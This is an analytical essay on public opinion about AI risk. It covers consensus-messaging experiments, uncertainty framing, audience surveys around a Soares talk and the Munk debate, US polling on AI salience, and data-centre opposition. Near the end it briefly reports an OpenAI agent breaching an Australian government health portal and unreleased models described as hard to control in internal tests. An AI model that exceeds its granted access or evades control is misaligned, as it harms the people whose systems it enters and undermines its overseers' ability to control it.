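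With an effect of 0.47, a randomly chosen person who saw the message would give a higher estimate than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 63% of the time. The effect on policy support was 0.02, so a person who saw the message would express more support barely more than half the time, which means the message barely increased support. The gateway belief model predicts this pattern.

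The message corrected estimates slightly more among right-leaning people and those who distrusted climate scientists, mainly because their estimates started lower. It also worked better on people who had not heard it before. Adding the 88% figure did not further increase worry or policy support. Participants already guessed that about 84% of experts saw a crisis, so they had little to learn. The researchers also suggest that 88% may be too low to persuade people, because even a little visible dissent can weaken a message. AI researchers agree much less than this about the chance of catastrophe.

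About two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, and the average participant already put the consensus at 85%, so the message might have a larger effect on the general public. But results from other samples and topics are similar. Across 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, a single consensus message raised perceived consensus by 0.55 standard deviations and belief in the scientific facts by 0.12.

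Researchers disagree more about the effect on policy support. One earlier meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others, found that climate messages had no effect on policy support. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) concludes that highlighting the consensus does increase support, through small changes in beliefs and emotions. Both could be right if the true increase is 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. Even an experiment with 7,000 people would probably miss an effect that small, and a campaign would need an enormous audience for it to matter.

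People may also need to know why agreement among scientists counts as evidence. Aart van Stekelenburg of Radboud University and colleagues explained what "scientific consensus" means before telling people what most scientists think. This corrected mistaken beliefs about the safety of GM food but worked less well for climate change, according to Newswise's *Understanding scientific consensus may correct misperceptions about GMOs but not climate change*.

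### Telling people that scientists disagree or aren't sure

Scientists can express uncertainty by reporting a dispute ("some of my colleagues disagree"), giving a range around a measurement ("between 16 and 24 people in 100") or admitting a gap in knowledge ("nobody knows yet whether this drug works"). *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) pooled 71 experiments with almost 63,000 participants to compare the effects of these three types. In each experiment, the comparison group read a similar message without the uncertainty.

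| What people read | Effect on credibility | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists disagree, or their evidence conflicts | −0.08 (may be chance) | −0.12 |
| The measurement is imprecise | −0.06 (may be chance) | −0.15 |
| Nobody knows yet | +0.09 | −0.05 (may be chance) |

Disagreement made the subject seem more uncertain by 0.41 standard deviations, the largest such effect of the three kinds of uncertainty. But it changed people's attitudes only slightly and had no clear effect on what they intended to do. Admitting that nobody knows made the source a little more credible, perhaps because it sounded honest. The figure for how imprecise measurements affect attitudes comes from only three results. An earlier review, *A Review of the Effects of Uncertainty in Science Communication*, found that error ranges and probabilities had either positive effects or none. Most of the negative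 effects in that review came from experiments on disagreement, which never had a positive effect.

Communicating uncertainty usually doesn't reduce trust in the source. In *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026) combined 28 studies and found no overall effect on trust; 23 of the studies individually found none. However, Guo and colleagues found that uncertainty of any kind slightly reduced credibility on health topics, though not on technology or the environment. Credibility also fell slightly in countries whose people tend to dislike uncertainty, such as South Korea, but most of that evidence comes from a single study.

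Effects on beliefs also depend on the subject. In *The Effects of Uncertainty Frames in Three Science Communication Topics*, Gustafson and Rice (2019) compared several kinds of uncertainty, including disagreement, on subjects that included climate change and GM food. Disagreement had a small negative effect for climate change but none for GM food.

These averages are hard to apply to AI because a "negative" effect can mean opposite things. In climate experiments, it usually means that people became less convinced of a danger, while in experiments on gene editing or nanotechnology, it may mean that they became less keen on the technology. Someone who hears that AI researchers are divided could become both less convinced that AI will cause a catastrophe and less willing to let companies build it. A single attitude score could not show both changes, so an experiment on AI would have to measure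 views on the danger and the policy separately.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the largest experiments on AI warnings to test whether stories about extinction make people less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. In three online experiments in 2024, they showed some participants five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, each with an opening paragraph. Other groups saw headlines about AI's present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

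The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In the first, people who read about extinction rated AI's capability to cause existential harm 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. In the third, the difference was 0.25 points.

Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the first experiment, extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms by 0.18 points. The second experiment provides the best evidence that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple comparisons. But in the larger third experiment, the difference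 was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, well within the range of chance. In every group of that experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that a few frightening headlines make readers forget about bias or jobs, but weaker evidence about political attention. Participants rated each kind of harm separately, so they could call all of them serious, whereas a parliamentary committee must divide limited time between topics such as extinction and hiring software. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not settle what happens to funding, expertise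 and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

### Other messages about AI

At least one team has tested consensus messages about AI, though the messages concerned its benefits. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which the messages increased perceived consensus. People who perceived more consensus also had more favourable beliefs, more hope and more support for AI research, but as in the 2015 climate experiment, these links are only correlations. Beliefs mattered more for people who doubted that scientists could work together well, and hope mattered more for people who didn't.

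In 2023, experts signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Days after its publication, in early June, Rethink Priorities asked American adults whether they agreed with it, and 59% did. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, a later Rethink Priorities survey, found that the most common reason for disagreeing was that other problems were more important. Another 23% of those who explained their disagreement rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction. To test whether the signatures persuaded anyone, the pollsters would have needed to show half the sample the same statement without mentioning that experts had signed it.

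Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 American adults 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked which was most compelling and which least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by ones about children, and messages about existential risk came last. They conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction.

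The ranking alone doesn't justify that conclusion. Someone who finds all four messages alarming still has to name one as the least compelling, so a message's rank doesn't show how many people it persuaded, if any. Measuring that would require a comparison group that saw no messages. Each theme also had only three messages, and one badly received line about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to demand AI regulation, so they have a practical interest in which message works, though their result disappoints anyone who hoped that warnings of extinction would be enough.

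### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about his and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people came. Soares and Kestin surveyed them before and after the event and report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

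They could match the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys. On average, these people put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 50.5% before the event and 56.9% afterwards. Their answers depended on how much they had previously heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
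| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing. Overall, 29 people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 left it unchanged.

The median risk estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the analysis counted every answer as the midpoint of its range. Someone who went from 59% to 61% would therefore count as having moved 20 points. The median moved from one range to the next, but the share of people who put the risk at 40% or more rose only from 57% to 65%.

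The survey had no control group of people who came for the same talk but were randomly assigned to hear one on another subject before answering the questions again. Without one, we can't tell how many answers would have changed anyway. Still, something about the evening probably raised the answers, since little else could have made 29 people more worried in about an hour. It could have been Soares's arguments, the mood of the room, or a feeling that people were expected to give a higher number after an hour of warnings. The survey's anonymity reduces the pressure to give an expected answer but doesn't remove it.

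Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some may have left because the talk didn't impress them. Even if none of the 40 had changed their minds, the average estimate would still have risen by about 4 points, so their absence can't explain the whole increase.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. This limits whom the result applies to, though it doesn't explain why their answers rose. The 15 people with little familiarity were curious enough to come, but most Americans who know little about AI risk would not have come. We therefore can't use a 12-point rise in this group to predict what the same talk would do on national television.

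Newcomers changed their views most, which fits the climate finding that a message works best on people who haven't heard it before. But Soares and Kestin asked about familiarity only after the event. People who felt they learned a lot from the talk may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand, which would exaggerate the pattern.

The ten experts rated their own expertise, and only two changed their answer. Both became less worried, which could easily happen by chance. The other eight may have already heard the arguments. Soares and Kestin suggest that experts may also have been more receptive to Kestin's counter-arguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human goals better because they learn from human writing. None of the ten became more worried after the event, but this doesn't show that experts reject the argument.

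Soares, who gave the talk, co-wrote both the book and the study, and Kestin, another of the study's authors, moderated. They had reasons to hope the event would work, and they chose what to ask. Their question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably made the estimates higher. But the wording was the same both times, so it doesn't explain the rise. They also reported the experts' answers, which don't make the talk look good. A repeat by people with no stake in the book would be most useful for answering questions the design left open, such as whether the audience was being polite.

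### When the experts answer each other

Soares spoke with a moderator at Harvard and had no opponent, whereas the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023 set Bengio and Tegmark against LeCun and Mitchell. Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed that AI research posed an existential threat, and 92% said the debate might change their minds. Afterwards, 64% agreed, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners because opinion had moved 3 percentage points their way.

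The second vote is unreliable. According to Karl von Wendt's *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, the voting system failed at the end, so people voted later by email, and it is unclear how many did. The video at first showed 61% agreeing rather than 64%. If people who already felt strongly were more likely to answer the email, the vote could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

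Munk Debates (2023) also announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but that can't be worked out from the two vote totals. If 15 of every 67 supporters and 12 of every 33 opponents had switched sides, support would have fallen by only 3 points, even though 27% of the audience had changed their minds. To count the switchers, the organisers would have needed to match each person's two votes, as Soares and Kestin did.

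A 3-point fall in an unreliable vote doesn't really support the gateway model, nor is it evidence against Mazur. The two events also don't show that one speaker raises concern while a debate cancels it out. The Toronto vote was a simple yes or no, so someone who went from 90% sure of the threat to 60% sure would have voted the same way both times. The audiences, speakers and years also differed.

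### Do the effects last?

Changes in perceived consensus can outlast the experiment. The 27-country study cites several climate studies that still detected these changes days or weeks later. Its researchers expect repeating the consensus figure to add less each time as people learn it, but one of the climate studies found that repetition still helped people who had encountered contradictory claims in the meantime.

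Counter-arguments do affect what people believe. In the experiment that Logemann and colleagues reanalysed, the Oregon petition lowered estimates of the climate consensus by 7 points but came nowhere near persuading people that scientists were evenly split. According to the Cultural Cognition Project, Dan Kahan doubts that laboratory results apply much to ordinary life, because people there meet competing messages and interpret them in ways that suit their group.

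Much less is known about how expert disagreement affects beliefs about AI. At Harvard, newcomers' confidence in their answers rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, more than any other group's. They might have kept their new estimates for years, or dropped them as soon as a computer scientist they trusted dismissed the book. Soares and Kestin could have tested this by surveying them again a month later, after sending half of them a good reply to the talk.

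### An experiment that could separate the four views

An experiment on AI could test all four views at once if it varied the reported views of experts, how much people read, what party leaders say and how trustworthy the source seems. Researchers should first survey a probability sample about their party, values, work and trust in AI companies. Several weeks later, they would randomly assign participants to read different articles for two weeks. A control group would read equally long articles about something else.

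Some participants would read one balanced article about the danger of advanced AI, and others would read ten with the same arguments in the same proportions. In each group, half would learn that 68% of AI researchers in the 2023 survey thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The other half would learn that 41% to 51%, depending on the wording of the question, put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment above 10%. Both statements are true, so the experimenters could change participants' impression of expert opinion without misleading them.

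The researchers could vary party cues honestly as well, because Donald Trump has both called the fears a "hoax" and said he doesn't mind guardrails. Some articles would quote one remark, some the other and some neither. To test trust, the researchers would pair a company's safety claim with a true account of a failure that either the company had disclosed or outsiders had exposed. In a partial precedent from China, *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang (2026) randomly assigned 635 adults to receive information about AI risk from scientists, governments, AI companies or other sources.

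Everyone would then estimate what share of researchers expect a catastrophe, how likely they themselves think one is, and whether governments should slow AI down. The four views predict different results:

| View | What should change people's answers |
|---|---|
| People follow experts | The survey figure, with estimates of expert opinion changing first |
| Quantity of coverage | Ten articles instead of one, whichever figure they quote |
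| People follow party leaders | Trump's remark, with Republicans moving towards it and Democrats perhaps away |
| Values, trust and experience | The company's record, and people's own earlier answers about work and trust |

More than one of these could be right, and the design would show how large each effect is compared with the others. Researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true effect of 0.1 standard deviations, about the size of the climate message's effect on beliefs. Detecting a difference of that size between Republicans' and Democrats' reactions would take about four times as many people.

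The researchers should ask the same questions again after three months and show half the participants a strong counter-argument in the meantime. Only Mazur's view predicts that the people who read ten articles will have returned to their earlier opinions by then.

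## How firm opinion on AI is, and whether it changes policy

Experiments can show what changes people's opinions on AI, but a politician deciding how to vote on a bill also wants to know how many people hold an opinion and how much they care about it. Polls measure how many fairly well. They are worse at measuring how much people care, because people can honestly say they are worried about something they rarely think about.

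### How pollsters get their figures

For its monthly poll, Gallup dials random telephone numbers, at least 80% of them mobiles. If someone answers a landline, the interviewer asks for the household member with the next birthday, so that the poll doesn't only reach whoever tends to pick up. Gallup then weights the answers. If young men make up 12% of adults but only 6% of the sample, for example, each young man's answers count twice. Weighting makes the sample more representative but the estimates less precise. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) gives a margin of error of 4 points for 1,200 people, about the same as for a simple random sample of 600.

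Other pollsters recruit a panel by writing to random addresses, then question its members online. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used one of these two methods and left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. As an extreme example of the errors opt-in panels can produce, he cites a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, the figure was 3%. Some people who sign up for paid surveys click through them without reading, which distorts estimates of rare opinions the most.

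Three of Roser's surveys show how much the choice of answers matters:

| Survey, 2026 | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned or more excited about AI | 52% | 9% | 37% chose it |
| Gallup: more harm or more good | 39% | 9% | About half chose it |
| Quinnipiac, March: more harm or more good in your daily life | 55% | 34% | Not offered |

In Pew's survey, 9% of Americans were positive about AI, and negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one. In Quinnipiac's, 34% were positive, and the ratio was less than two to one. Pew offered a middle answer and Quinnipiac didn't, and many people who would choose the middle presumably lean towards "more good" without it. Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, where people notice AI's benefits most easily. A campaigner could use either figure and cite a good poll for it.

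The direction of opinion on AI is much more stable than the size of the gap between negative and positive views. More people were negative than positive in all five surveys. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In Pew's surveys, the balance has become more negative since 2021, when negative answers outnumbered positive ones by about two to one. Pew introduced the question differently that year, with a short definition that gave recognising speech and pictures as examples. These mild examples may have made AI sound more harmless, but they probably don't explain the whole change.

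Wording matters even when two good polls take place in the same week. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll in late September 2026 said AI was developing "too fast". The Quinnipiac University Poll asked what AI companies should do. In that poll, 47% of respondents said companies should slow down and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, so 77% favored some kind of restraint. Some people who think the pace is about right may still see no harm in slowing down.

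Americans are unusually wary of AI. In a 25-country survey that Pew published in October 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34% in the median country and 16% in South Korea. In 2024 Ipsos found that 83% of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed people online, which in China leaves out many poorer and rural people, so the true gap may be smaller.

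### Does it matter who pays for the poll?

In the 2025 poll from the Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, about two in three Americans opposed creating it without proof of safety. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% wanted companies to stop. The institute's figure may still be accurate, because the two polls asked different questions. The institute asked about superhuman systems, and few people would support building something that nobody has shown to be safe. Quinnipiac asked about powerful systems and also let people choose a slowdown instead.

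Sponsors don't always get the results that suit them. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% put speed first. Quinnipiac, which had no such sponsor, found in 2026 that 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, and 9% opposed them. When groups with opposite interests and an independent pollster all find large majorities for safety rules, sponsorship is unlikely to explain the results. Sponsors can still choose which questions to ask and withhold disappointing results.

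### Expecting extinction, voting on prices

The Argument, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. It found that 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not list AI.

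These figures imply that voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to make it a priority. Of all voters, 27% thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but did not list AI, so only about 2% did both, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely. The other 4 points of the 6% who listed AI came from the remaining 73% of voters, or about one in eighteen of them. Both fractions are rough because the figures are rounded.

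Voters could choose only two issues, so the headline's "don't care" is too strong. Someone who thinks AI will cause extinction in a hundred years may reasonably base their vote on this year's rent.

Other polls before the midterm elections of 3 November put AI's importance anywhere from almost nothing to 42%, depending on how they asked about it. Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked likely voters in competitive districts to name one top priority. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes AP-NORC and Gallup polls that asked about each issue separately. Lange's *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (2026) summarises a Reuters/Ipsos poll that did the same and finished on the eve of the vote.

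| What people had to do | Share choosing AI or data centres | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Name the country's most important problem, unprompted (July) | Under 0.5%, for technology of any kind | Gallup |
| Choose the top priority for Congress (May) | 1% | Navigator Research |
| Choose their two top issues (May–June) | 6% | Jain |
| Say whether building data centres is extremely important to their vote (October) | 30% | EconoTimes |
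| Say whether AI is among the most important issues in their vote (October) | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Say whether limiting data centres is very important or the most important issue (October–November) | 42% | Lange |

When people can call every issue important, they don't have to choose between them. In the AP-NORC poll, 35% named AI, 85% the economy and 64% the war with Iran. When Reuters/Ipsos asked registered voters for the one issue that would decide their vote, 48% chose the cost of living. On election day, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026).

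Gallup asks people almost every month, in an open question, to name the most important problem, and this is the best check on whether September's alarm made AI more salient. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI. The nearest, "Advancement of computers/technology", was below 0.5% from May to July and 1% from August to October. The rise came before Jacob Coxon's resignation and could be as small as a change from 0.4% to 0.6%. A month of headlines about extinction therefore had no visible effect on what people named as the biggest problem.

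The category probably misses some concern about AI, because someone who answers "jobs" after a chatbot has taken over their work would count under unemployment. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of American workers in September 2026 worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up 7 points from a year earlier. But only 1% to 3% of Americans named unemployment or jobs to Gallup in the first seven months of the year, so AI would still rank far below prices or immigration even if all of those answers were counted as concern about AI.

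### Shallow, or crowded out?

These figures may mean that most opinions on AI are shallow. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people have no real view on issues they seldom think about, and make up an answer to be polite. When researchers had asked the same Americans the same question several times, many changed sides almost at random. The Argument's poll seems to fit this account. People who said AI would probably kill everyone were about as likely as others to call it important, though anyone who firmly believed this should surely be more likely to. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, said in a discussion of the poll that opinion on AI was forming "in real time" and that nothing about it was stable.

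The other reading is that the concern is sincere but other problems are more pressing. Petrol prices had surged since the war with Iran began in February, and people pay them every week. Jain, who directs the magazine's polling, thinks the danger from AI stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then move very quickly. He compares it with abortion. Americans had long told pollsters that they opposed ending the constitutional right to it, but how much the issue would hurt Republicans was not clear from polls until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022.

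Prices and anger at the government could have displaced AI in answers to Gallup's question, since both were already high in January. The war itself can't have done so, because mentions of technology were already below 0.5% that month.

The consistent direction of the polls is also evidence that people aren't answering at random. If they were, small changes of wording should sometimes produce a majority that welcomes AI, and none did in Roser's comparison. But a vague, steady unease would produce the same pattern, so this consistency shows only that people have a general feeling about AI, not that they hold a settled view on extinction or any particular law.

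Voters may also see no way to vote on AI. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. In the September AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party to handle AI. Someone who is very worried about AI but sees no difference between the candidates on it has good reason to vote on another issue, such as health care. If that is common, AI should become more important to voters once one party makes a clear promise on it, even without a new disaster.

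A pollster could test which reading is right by asking the same people about extinction again after a few months, and asking what they would give up to reduce the risk. The opinion was shallow if many of the 27% now thought extinction unlikely, and sincere if they still held it and would accept, say, higher prices for a slower and safer industry.

### When governments follow opinion

Political scientists have often tested whether policy follows public opinion. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) examined 357 shifts in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. Policy moved in the same direction as opinion about twice as often as in the opposite direction, though in a third of the cases it did not change. Policy followed large shifts more often than small ones. Opinion may not have caused all of these changes, because a war or a recession can influence both voters and legislators.

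Martin Gilens and Page (2014) were much more pessimistic. They compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with the views of average citizens, wealthy citizens and interest groups, and found that average citizens had almost no influence independent of the other two groups. Critics replied that middle-income and wealthy Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that each side won about half the time when they disagreed. The critics did not dispute the finding that the American system strongly favours leaving things as they are, which matters more for AI. Even proposals that about 80% of the public supported became policy less than half the time.

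Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 state policies with opinion in each state and found that the policies matched the majority's view only about half the time, but more often on issues that got a lot of attention. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper argues that business lobbyists usually win when voters pay little attention to an issue, because politicians rely on companies for expertise and don't expect to win votes by opposing them.

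Politicians also have to know what voters want. In the spring of 2026, Punchbowl News asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters, and 93% chose inflation while 6% chose AI or data centres (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, 2026). The staff judged voters' priorities about right. This evidence suggests that Congress will do little about AI despite the 86% who want safety standards, because few people vote on the issue.

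### What moved Washington in 2026?

By 4 December Congress had passed none of the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Passing a bill is harder than sponsoring one to respond to worried voters, because it means overcoming companies that can spend heavily at the next election.

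Officials rather than legislators took the federal government's most forceful step. In June an executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models. That month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the arrangement as licensing in practice. Pressure from voters is an unlikely cause, since hardly anyone was naming technology as the country's main problem and the September warnings were still months away. Security is a much better explanation. Export controls exist to keep technology from foreign rivals, and in April Anthropic had itself restricted a new model because of its hacking ability.

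Donald Trump's brief openness to guardrails in early November is harder to explain. He had some reason to worry about voters, since 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll, and he opposed "robust" regulation again after the election. He may have softened his language for the election, but two remarks are too few to establish that. He mostly kept to the argument that rules could let China get ahead, which voters find less persuasive than he does. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

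Companies' promises don't clearly follow the polls either. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models that were hard to control in internal tests. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. Both companies were responding to their own staff and test results. Public distrust may have added pressure, although the leaders of AI companies don't stand for election. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in those leaders.

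Incidents can prompt a government to act faster than polls can. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, the government learned of it in September, and by November it was planning stricter rules, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Voters may still have played a part, because ministers know that people will blame them for the next breach.

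Lobbying is the hardest influence to detect because it often succeeds when no law passes. A bill may die in committee because companies opposed it or because no voter asked about it, and in Culpepper's account, voters' inattention is what allows companies to block it. Researchers could better distinguish these influences by comparing legislators. If those in close races moved towards regulation after the September polls and those in safe seats did not, voters would be the likely cause. If legislators' positions instead followed the donations they received, lobbying would be the likely cause. If nearly all of them moved within days of a serious breach, that would suggest the breach was the cause.

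### Data centres

Opposition to AI has had its clearest effect on data centres. In September, Quinnipiac found that 72% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported it. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported similar results for Gallup in May. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance when it takes up a physical location.

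Some local governments have acted on public opposition to data centres. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously not to annex the site of a large planned data centre after residents crowded into meetings to object to the water and power it would use. That December, the council of nearby Chandler unanimously rejected another, although the former senator Kyrsten Sinema had lobbied for it and warned that the federal government might soon take the decision away from them. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that were blocked or delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Of that, $18 billion was blocked and the rest was delayed, and delays can have other causes, such as a shortage of power.

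A preference for leaving things as they are protects AI companies in Congress, where inaction lets them go on building more powerful systems, but it works against them in local councils, whose approval they need to build a data centre. The neighbours also know exactly what they would lose, when the vote is and which few councillors will cast it. Councillors, unlike members of Congress, don't have to worry about competition with China.

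But a council can only reject a data centre, not AI itself. After Tucson's vote, the developer pursued the same site outside the city's control, with a cooling system that would use much less water. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centres from raising residents' bills, and to stop asking for local property tax breaks. These are real concessions to public opinion and address the neighbours' complaints, but they don't address the objection of voters who think nobody can control advanced AI.
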